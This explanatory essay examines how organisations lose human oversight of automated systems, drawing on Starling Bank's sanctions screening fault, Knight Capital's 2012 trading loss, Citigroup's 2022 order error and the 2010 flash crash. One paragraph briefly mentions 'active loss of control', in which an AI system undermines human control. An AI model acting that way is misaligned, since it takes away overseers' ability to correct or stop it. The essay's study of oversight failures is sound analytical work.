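# Detecting the loss of human oversight over automated systems that society depends on

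## What does it mean to depend on automated decisions, and to oversee them?

Banks, welfare offices, stock exchanges and power networks hand a large share of their routine decisions to software. An automated decision is a software output that takes effect unless a person steps in, such as a payment, a debt notice or a share order. Organisations that run such systems usually appoint people to watch them and to intervene when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that for many of them the duties start only on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. When a system almost always works, the people watching it may lose the habit, the knowledge or the means to intervene, and neither they nor their superiors have much occasion to find out while it keeps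 working. Sociologists and engineers, as well as regulators, have a part in working out how such a loss comes to light and whether anybody can measure it before a breakdown.

### Infrastructure as a relation

The usual vocabulary for systems that people stop noticing comes from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996). Star and Ruhleder were ethnographers attached to the Worm Community System, a software project that aimed to link some 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode worm. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the system, but most never signed on, because it ran on Unix machines and windowing software that its designers took for granted and few biologists knew how to install. Many turned to simpler Internet tools instead.

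In the account they built around this failure, infrastructure has eight properties, which payment screening at a bank can illustrate. A bank must not serve people under financial sanctions, so software compares customers and payments with an official list and raises an alert when it finds a possible match. An analyst examines the alert, and everything else goes through. Starling, an app-based British bank, is an unusually well-documented example thanks to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it almost £29 million.

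Screening is embedded: it sits inside account opening and payment processing, and customers never meet it as a separate thing. It is transparent in use, meaning that nobody has to assemble it afresh for each payment. It has reach beyond a single site or event, so that a matching rule dating from July 2017 still governed the screening of about 3.5 million Starling customers in January 2023. People learn it as part of membership. A new analyst picks up from colleagues what an alert is and which ones to close, while an outsider has to study what the insiders no longer think about. (Starling's written procedure did not explain what a screening alert was.)

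Infrastructure and conventions of practice also shape each other. Star and Ruhleder's example is the typewriter keyboard, which generations of typists learned and which was then carried over to computers. In a bank, the number of analysts on shift limits how many alerts the software can usefully raise, and the alerts in turn shape the work of the shift. Screening also embodies standards, because it connects to other systems through common formats and a common register, which in Britain is the government's Consolidated List. It is built on an installed base and inherits that base's weaknesses. Starling, for example, rescreened its customers only every fourteen days, an interval left over from when it was a much smaller bank, and it checked payments with a tool designed for checking customers.

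The last property of infrastructure is that it becomes visible when it breaks down. Few shoppers had probably thought about PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits before it failed, wholly or largely, in August 2025. Millions of suspicious debits then reached German banks, which blocked them. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* gives two estimates of the sum. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung put it at more than 10 billion euros, while a banking source put it somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions.

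All eight properties depend on a person's relation to the system. Star and Ruhleder write that the water system is a working part of making dinner for a cook, something to repair for a plumber, and a variable in an equation for a city planner. They therefore ask *when* something is an infrastructure, and for whom. In *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, Schinkel (2023) applies this point to algorithms and cites the anthropologist Brian Larkin's caution that some infrastructure is highly visible. Payment screening is invisible to the person buying shoes, a queue of cases to the analyst, and a set of matching rules to the engineer who maintains it.

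The people who work on a system every day know it best, but responsibility for it often lies with people who rarely deal with it directly. In September 2021 the regulator required Starling to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers. The engineers who had to change the software did not know about the requirement, and senior managers had different ideas about which of them was responsible for it. The bank opened 54,359 accounts in breach of the requirement. Bad management explains much of this, but the managers were also overseeing a kind of system that looks finished to them even though the people who work on it see many unfinished parts.

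### Use, dependence and unseen dependence

Using a system means running work through it, while dependence is how much a function would fail or worsen if the system went away. An organization can use a system heavily without depending on it at all. If two banks send the same number of payments through the same screening tool, but one keeps a second tool and staff who know how to run it, that bank depends on the first tool far less. Nobody can measure this difference from usage logs, because dependence concerns a situation that has not happened.

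After repairing its screening system in February 2023, Starling ran its 3.5 million active customers through it in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts. If a clerk took a minute to look up each customer in an alphabetical list, a single pass would take about 58,000 hours, and the bank now screens every customer daily. A fallback is a way to keep a function going when the automated system is unavailable, and no manual fallback exists at that scale. A realistic fallback would have to be other software or a decision to do less business for a while.

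Dependence is unseen when the people responsible for a function do not know about it or have not recorded it. The German banks knew that they handled PayPal's debits, but they depended on a filter inside another company. That dependence was unseen at any bank that had not listed the filter in its risk register, even if a technician there could have described it. The filter was also a shared dependency, which is a single supplier, component or signal whose failure affects many users at once. No bank could have learned this from its own records alone, because they would not show what other banks depended on.

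### The four abilities

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to notice that a system is going wrong, understand why, stop or correct it, and carry on without it. Most published definitions cover noticing, understanding and intervening in some form. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires that an overseer have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge to see what needs doing and when), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

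The ability to carry on without the system gets less attention. Gaube and colleagues come close to it with "handover", in which people take over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, includes a periodic test of how operators decide without the system's help. The case for including this ability in the definition is that organisations can come to depend on a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it increasingly difficult to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. For example, if stopping a system also stops that month's salaries, few people will do it on suspicion alone.

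Each of the four can go missing while others remain.

Starling lost the ability to notice a fault in its sanctions screening. From July 2017, a misconfiguration meant that the software compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residence, 39 out of 3,088. The bank fixed this within eleven days of discovering it on 30 January 2023. Before that, it had no regular figures on alert volumes, and for seven months the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Noticing a fault also takes more than having the information on file. In March 2021, the FCA had written to the bank that in practice it screened only against people known to live in the UK or to have links with it, but the bank took almost two more years to trace this to a fault.

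The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could feel the nose of the aircraft drop unexpectedly, but they didn't understand why. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), poor training and limited information about MCAS, the automatic system responsible, left them hesitating or struggling to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Their lack of understanding also weakened their ability to correct the system, so the four abilities are separable but depend on one another.

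The same EDPS paper gives an example of oversight without the power to stop a system. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

In the PayPal affair, the banks noticed the surge and stopped it, but they had no way to keep legitimate payments going. They apparently could not quickly tell good debits from bad ones in such numbers, so some lenders halted PayPal's direct debits and online merchants waited for their money, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reported.

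The four abilities do not include the will to use them, which Sterz and colleagues cover in their condition about intentions. The standard example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019 based on automated income matching. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The distinction between ability and will seems worth keeping because better training and clearer screens would not change the targets, though one could argue that employees have little power to override a system if using it means missing their targets.

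### Nominal oversight and the loop

Oversight is nominal when people are formally in charge but lack at least one of the four abilities. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options", a term that also covers a malfunctioning stop button. People with such powers may still take the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, to describe a human expert who lacks meaningful control and is there to absorb liability.

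People often describe oversight by the human's position relative to a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the best-known definitions, which concern weapons. A human is in the loop if the machine uses force only on a human command, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and out of the loop if the machine acts without any human input. In payment screening, an analyst who must release each flagged payment is in the loop, and a supervisor who can halt payments that are otherwise released automatically is on the loop.

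These labels describe how an organisation has arranged the work, but are a poor guide to how well anyone does it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the human on the loop was in effect out of it. Supervision can be this limited even when a human in the loop must approve each output. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases in which officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the target. By the strict definition, an output that waits for approval is not an automated decision, but if the approval always comes, the difference is only formal. Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". The EDPS sensibly concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat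 the system as if it were operating autonomously.

In AI safety, a decline of this kind falls under passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) credits Yoshua Bengio with distinguishing active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on what humans can no longer do, regardless of the machines' capabilities. On that view, a badly configured name-matching program can contribute to a loss of control, just as an advanced AI system can.

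### The problem of timing

On an ordinary day, a bank with all four abilities looks much the same as a bank with none. Both clear payments and have a named person in charge. If dependence becomes visible only when a system breaks down, then the breakdown is also the first real test of oversight, and it comes when failing the test does the most harm. The alternative is to deliberately examine systems that normally go unnoticed, which the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker calls "infrastructural inversion", and to look for leading indicators, measurements that change before a failure. These are hard to find. A weekly count of alerts would have exposed Starling's fault years earlier, but only as a symptom of a failure already under way. The lack of any record that the screening system had been tested comes closer to a leading indicator, because anyone could have found that gap before a sanctioned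 customer opened an account.

Most of the evidence on whether such signs exist, and whether anyone heeds them, comes from a few well-documented failures. Two of these are Robodebt and Horizon, the faulty accounting software whose figures the British Post Office used to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Both systems did harm for years while their owners defended them, which counts against the idea that breakdown makes a system visible. Telephone, broadcasting and power networks take exact time from navigation satellites, and faults in that signal have revealed users who did not know they relied on it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in a market that nobody could observe as a whole. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes through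 its own order-routing software, after nobody acted on automatic warning e-mails.

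## Why did Knight Capital's warnings go unread in 2012?

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, counting its own trades and those of its customers. Most of what outsiders know about its failure comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight paid $12 million and neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

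### How 212 orders became four million trades

The fault was in Knight's order router, SMARS, a program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A customer who wants 1,000 shares may not find one seller with 1,000 to offer, so a router splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them wherever shares are available. It must also count the shares bought, so that after buying 600 it looks for only 400 more, and after buying all 1,000 it stops.

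Power Peg, an old function of the router, worked this way. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it. In 2005 programmers moved the share counter earlier in the router's code to use it in another application, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Without the counter, Power Peg could not detect that an order was complete. In the example above, it would keep trying to buy 1,000 shares however many it had already bought. This did no harm for seven years because no orders went to Power Peg.

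On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was to open on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for the programme to replace its old Power Peg code. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, which had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code and none had the old. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

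On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the custom

orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

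Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. (The $440 million figure that also circulates is the firm's first estimate, which Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos* reported the next day.) Within a week Knight had to raise $400 million from investors, and it told the market that the loss of confidence would otherwise have threatened its ability to operate (Knight Capital Group, 2012). It merged with a competitor in July 2013.

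### Ninety-seven e-mails

From about 8:01 in the morning, Knight also received orders for the new programme that customers wanted it to trade before the exchange opened at 9:30. These orders were not among the 212, but they ran into the same installation mistake, and an internal system e-mailed a group of Knight staff each time it rejected one. It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who had followed up the first ones would have had almost an hour and a half to find the eighth server.

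According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. The warnings went unread because reading them was nobody's job. Staff did not use the messages after the market opened either, although they were then looking for the information they contained.

The engineer John Allspaw thinks that even this explains little. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he says one would need to know whether the system had sent such e-mails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough information for an engineer to act on. He also asks whether the story would read differently if there had been one e-mail, or 10,000.

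An alert is evidence of a fault only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when there is a fault than when there isn't. If Knight's staff got dozens of reject messages on an ordinary morning, 97 more were almost no evidence of a problem. If they normally got none, a single message should have been enough to alert them. The SEC did not publish how many they normally got, so nobody outside the firm can say how blameworthy it was not to respond. The wording may not have helped either, because someone who remembered that the firm had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier could have found "disabled" reassuring.

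An unread alert is a correct signal that reaches people who have no duty, habit or reason to act on it. At Starling, by contrast, the faulty screening produced no alerts to read. Unread alerts are easy to overlook in an audit because the signal and a list of recipients both exist. To find the problem, an auditor has to ask what the recipients do with the alerts.

### Forty-five minutes

Once the market opened, senior staff did notice a large position building up in Knight's 33 Account, where its systems put trades that they could not match to an unfilled customer order. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, officials on the exchange floor also saw the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source. The first of the four abilities that make up oversight had failed before 9:30 and then worked only imperfectly, when the problem was already expensive.

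The second, understanding, failed for longer. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main risk-monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place. It did not show the position limits, which staff had to know by heart, and it raised no alarm when a position passed its limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong on the morning of the failure. The cause was also hard to guess. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of software maintenance with AI coding agents, points out that understanding the failure meant examining code and server settings inherited from seven years before.

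Knight could have stopped the trading without understanding it. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not tied it to an automatic stop. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Had they built up evenly, the account would have passed $2 million within the first second. A stop at that figure might also have tripped on ordinary days, but even one set a hundred times higher would have halted the trading early. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit. Knight also capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

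That left the decision to people, who had no rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

As Allspaw notes, most engineers would try going back to the last working version after a bad installation, though Knight's decision to do so looks absurd with hindsight. A rollback is safe only if the old version can safely handle current orders, which nobody had checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the Knight case that firms should automate such rollbacks. The book also recommends removing dead code, and unless Knight had done that too, an automatic rollback would have made the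 same mistake sooner.

A rule might not have been enough to make someone stop the router, because the downside of stopping is certain and the benefit is visible only if the decision turns out to be right. In a series of posts, Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which deliberately halted trading for several hours in July 2015 after a technical fault. He and three colleagues thought the exchange deserved applause, but the New York Times ran a piece that, by his account, called the halt unnecessary. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, add that regulators can make firms reluctant to stop. Market makers had to quote prices continuously, so a firm that suspected a malfunction might keep trading for fear of punishment. It is unknown whether anyone at Knight had such worries that morning.

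Little is also known about the fourth ability, carrying on without the system. The SEC found that Knight had no rule for disconnecting the router, which handled 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares, but its findings do not cover how the firm would have served its customers afterwards. Knight had rehearsed for a disaster, though the rehearsal did not go well.

### Reviews that counted the controls

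In October 2011 Knight used made-up data for a weekend test of its disaster recovery. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake, and its software quoted prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by confining that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but they covered only one system. The loss had also shown that Knight's software could send wrong orders to the market without anything stopping it, and the firm did not check whether its other systems could do the same.

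*Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim) offers one reason why organisations respond so narrowly. In its experiments, many participants who had completed an "if only" thought about an accident chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies did not otherwise appeal to them. People tend to pick a human action as the thing that should have gone differently, and then choose a remedy to match. The same habit could lead a reader of the Knight case to conclude, wrongly, that the main lesson is that staff should read their e-mail.

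The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, gave Knight formal occasions to examine its controls more widely. It required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and against orders beyond their financial limits, to review those controls regularly, and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that each worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

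Later reviews were no better. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. They also spent much of their time correcting the firm's description of its systems, which at first left out a major trading group. The description did not include the desk responsible for the test-data loss until July 2012, nine months after the loss.

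In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, stating that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The rule required a statement that its controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beforehand, and all believed that the firm complied. The wording error probably mattered less than that mistaken belief, because a correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same reviews and would have been false.

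When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, the head of its Market Abuse Unit, said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Brokers cannot answer that from an inventory of existing controls, and Knight's trouble arose because it had no control between its router and the market.

Allspaw objects to this reasoning. He argues that any control looks inadequate after an accident, and that the same controls would have passed as reasonable if there had been no accident. He has a point about the e-mails, because nobody could have known in advance that they were important. But the missing limits are different, because the SEC had required automatic checks at the gateway to the market well before the accident, as a reader commented under his post. Anyone at Knight could have found out in July 2012, without hindsight, that the router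 had no such check.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody at Knight had to act on the e-mails. At Citigroup's London trading firm ten years later, the software showed the warnings to the person who had made the error and blocked the trade until that person responded. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm in May 2024. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

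On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The screen had a field for checking the total value, but the outside price feed it relied on was unavailable. The program substituted a price of minus one for each unit and displayed a total of minus 58,000,000, so the trader saw the expected figure and went on.

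A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were "soft", and the trader dismissed them all with one button without reading to the end of the list. The one warning about the size of the whole basket included no figure, again because of the missing feed.

The length of the list of 711 warnings cannot be the whole explanation. The next window had a short table that correctly showed the total remaining after the hard blocks, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK". People who have just checked a number and found it right may not look at it again. Habit may also have played a part. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had told the firm that the warning window appeared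 frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were right to override soft warnings. Both facts were on record at least seventeen months before the error, and both were signs that the warnings no longer worked.

Two teams were supposed to watch the trading as it happened. One was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the order went in. That desk did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, although its monitoring system showed that they all came from one trader. As European share prices fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an e-mail about the other eight at 9:31, got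 no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had long since cancelled the order. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked something correctly, and saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The cancellation went through at 9:10, after $1.4 billion of sales and a loss of $48 million.

Automatic limits had done much better than people. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket at the start, and the trading system later rejected or suspended another $170 billion. The trading algorithm was also designed to spread the sales over the whole day, so only a little of the basket had reached the market after fourteen minutes. Knight's router had no such safeguard. A single hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket, and Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

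The PRA also describes an earlier incident at the same firm that resembles Knight's much more closely. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug caused this change to switch off the router's check for duplicate orders as well. One day in May the router began to produce about 600 child orders a second in a single stock, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff cancelled the parent order. Citigroup's monitoring teams did not notice the problem because the alerts came from the check that was off. The exchange noticed the orders and told the firm.

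### Bad engineering or lost oversight?

Many engineers would say that the Knight case has little to do with oversight. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls it a "systemic breakdown of software engineering principles", and the evidence for that is strong. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, tested it in 2005, chosen a new flag in 2012, or compared the eight servers before the launch. Any one of these steps would have prevented the disaster without anyone having to watch the market.

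This explains why the fault existed, but not why it ran for 45 minutes. A character in *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a philosophical dialogue about errors in programs, finds the delay harder to believe than the bug. Clearfield and colleagues calculate that the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million, which the firm might have survived. But the means of stopping a router also have to be engineered, as does a risk screen that shows the limits. Bad engineering and weak oversight overlap as explanations here, because much of what Knight built badly was the equipment for overseeing its other systems.

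Whether Knight "lost" oversight is more doubtful. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that its staff could once halt the router quickly and then forgot how. The firm seems mostly never to have had that ability. It had nominal oversight, with people in charge, a risk screen, regular reviews and a signed certificate. The only thing it clearly lost was knowledge. In 2012 its programmers knew that Power Peg was still on the servers, because they planned to remove it, but they apparently didn't know that it could no longer stop.

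The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents will happen however well an organisation is run. He called them "normal accidents" and expected them wherever parts interact in ways that people cannot foresee and failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants and concluded that automated markets fit this description. They still recommend that trading firms adopt the habits of organisations with very few accidents, such as reporting and studying small failures, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. The Knight case seems to support both points. Few people would have foreseen how a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server would combine, but a limit on the router's total trading would have worked even if nobody had.

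Citigroup's trading error is harder to blame on bad engineering alone. The bank had much that Knight lacked, including hard limits, real-time alerts and two teams to receive them, and its auditors had documented weaknesses. The error still got past everyone whose job was to catch it. A warning window with 711 lines is arguably bad engineering too, and the figures support using more hard limits and relying less on people. But people have to set the limits and keep them up to date, and this form of oversight is even easier to neglect than watching a screen. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later.

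## Why could nobody see the whole market during the 2010 flash crash?

The faults at Knight and Citigroup each began inside one firm, and that firm could have stopped them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main programs did what their owners had set them to do, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another. Two regulators oversee the markets involved, the SEC for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, which are contracts on the later value of something. Their staffs published a joint report on 30 September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of its summary.

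### A sale at 9 per cent of volume

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. The E-Mini traded only on one electronic platform, run by the Chicago exchange operator CME. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) describe the E-Mini market as the one where traders first discover what the index is worth.

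Share prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual-fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

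The seller had sold as much in a single day once in the previous twelve months. That time, its staff entered some of the orders by hand and used algorithms based on price, time and volume for the rest. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

A volume target slows the seller down when the market is quiet, which works as long as volume is a fair measure of how many people want to buy. It stops working when fast traders buy contracts only to resell them seconds later. Each resale counts as volume, so the seller speeds up even though nobody new has agreed to keep the contract. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the staff report, describes this loop as central to the crash.

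In this made-up example, other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program begins by selling 900. The table gives its sales per minute, depending on how often each contract it sells changes hands within the minute.

| Times each contract changes hands | First minute | Second minute | Third minute | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,636 |
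| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | never |

In the middle row, 900 contracts changing hands five times add 4,500 to the volume, bringing it to 14,500, and 9 per cent of that is 1,305. In general, if each contract changes hands *k* times, sales level off at 900 / (1 − 0.09*k*), as long as *k* is below about 11. Above that, each round of selling adds enough volume to make the next round larger. The example leaves out falling prices, which brought in more sellers on the day and raised volume further.

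By 2:41 the fast traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, close to the most they usually hold, and they began to sell. With few other buyers, they sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Anyone judging by volume would have seen a very busy market, but the standing offers to buy had dropped to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

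At 2:45:28 Stop Logic, a safeguard on CME's platform that needs no human decision to act, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It is meant to prevent a chain reaction in which each fall in price sets off further automatic sell orders. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), but the platform executed no trades. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed.

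### Shares for a cent

The fall had already spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who make money from price differences between related markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold either the corresponding shares or a fund that tracked the index. As share prices fell, trading programs hit preset limits and paused at many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell.

The people at each of these firms then had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether the prices were data errors, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Many withdrew from the market. Others fell back on trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

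Many of the firms that withdrew still had "stub quotes" in the market. These were quotes at absurd prices that firms posted to meet a formal duty to quote, and nobody expected them to lead to a trade. Once the real quotes were gone, orders to buy or sell at any price matched with the stubs. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and some other securities sold for as much as $100,000. CME Group's own account, *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), points out that the exchange operator's futures were already recovering while single stocks were still falling elsewhere.

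Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their earlier prices, and the exchanges cancelled all of them after the close. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their earlier prices. The Dow Jones index of leading shares, which had dropped by almost 1,000 points, ended the day 348 points down.

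### Every firm watched its own program

Most of the firms involved seem to have had reasonable oversight of their own systems. The mutual-fund company would have found no error by watching its program, which was selling at the rate the company had chosen. The firms whose programs paused had noticed that something was wrong and stopped, which Knight failed to do two years later.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined 15,422 accounts that traded the E-Mini on 6 May and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for more than a quarter of the volume, yet their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. The paper notes that a reader could not pick out 6 May from a chart of their holdings on four successive days if the dates and prices were removed. A position limit would have stopped Knight within a second or so, but these traders would probably not have triggered one.

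A firm that stops trading in a market it does not understand protects itself, and hardly anyone notices, but if many firms stop within the same minute, the market can run out of buyers. No firm's risk manager was responsible for considering this danger, and none could have seen the other firms' limits.

The exchanges and regulators were in a better position, but not by much. CME could see every order for E-Minis, and each stock exchange could see its own orders. The SEC had no single record of orders across the stock exchanges, let alone one that took in the futures. There were signs of strain beforehand. From about one o'clock, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was pausing trading in individual shares far more often than usual, and the shrinking offers for E-Minis were partly public, because CME published the ten nearest price levels on each side. Somebody who put these facts together could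 have concluded that the market was fragile, though not that a $4 billion sale was about to start. (Researchers later proposed a statistic called VPIN as a warning of such conditions, and its value is in dispute.)

Reconstructing the crash afterwards was also slow. Five days after it, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) declared in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer from regulators. A preliminary report on 18 May already described a firm that had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. But the full report, which described the feedback loop and the two separate collapses in futures and shares, did not come out until 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

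Futures trading was easier to reconstruct than share trading. CME's records showed the account behind every trade and the order of trades within each second. For shares, regulators had to merge records from separate sources, a slow process "prone to error", according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Some sources shared no fields that could be used to match an order in one with a trade in another. Investigators also had to ask firms why their programs had stopped, because trading records don't include the reasons.

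### How much did one sale explain?

CME disputed the emphasis on the 75,000 contracts, arguing that the sale was a legitimate hedge in a market that was already falling and a tiny part of the day's trading. Waddell & Reed defended itself in similar terms. The sale made up only about 1.5 per cent of the 5.1 million contracts traded that day, but this is a weak defence because the program sold them all within 20 minutes, when few people were buying.

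During the 13 minutes of falling prices, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 of those 80,000. Without it, the sellers would have offered only about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed. This subtraction makes the staff report's case look stronger than it is, since some of the buyers presumably came in only because the price had fallen. CME also had a point about the rest of the order. The program sold its other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, faster than before, while the price was rising. The large sale, with its careless setting, was harmful only because the other participants were about to stop buying.

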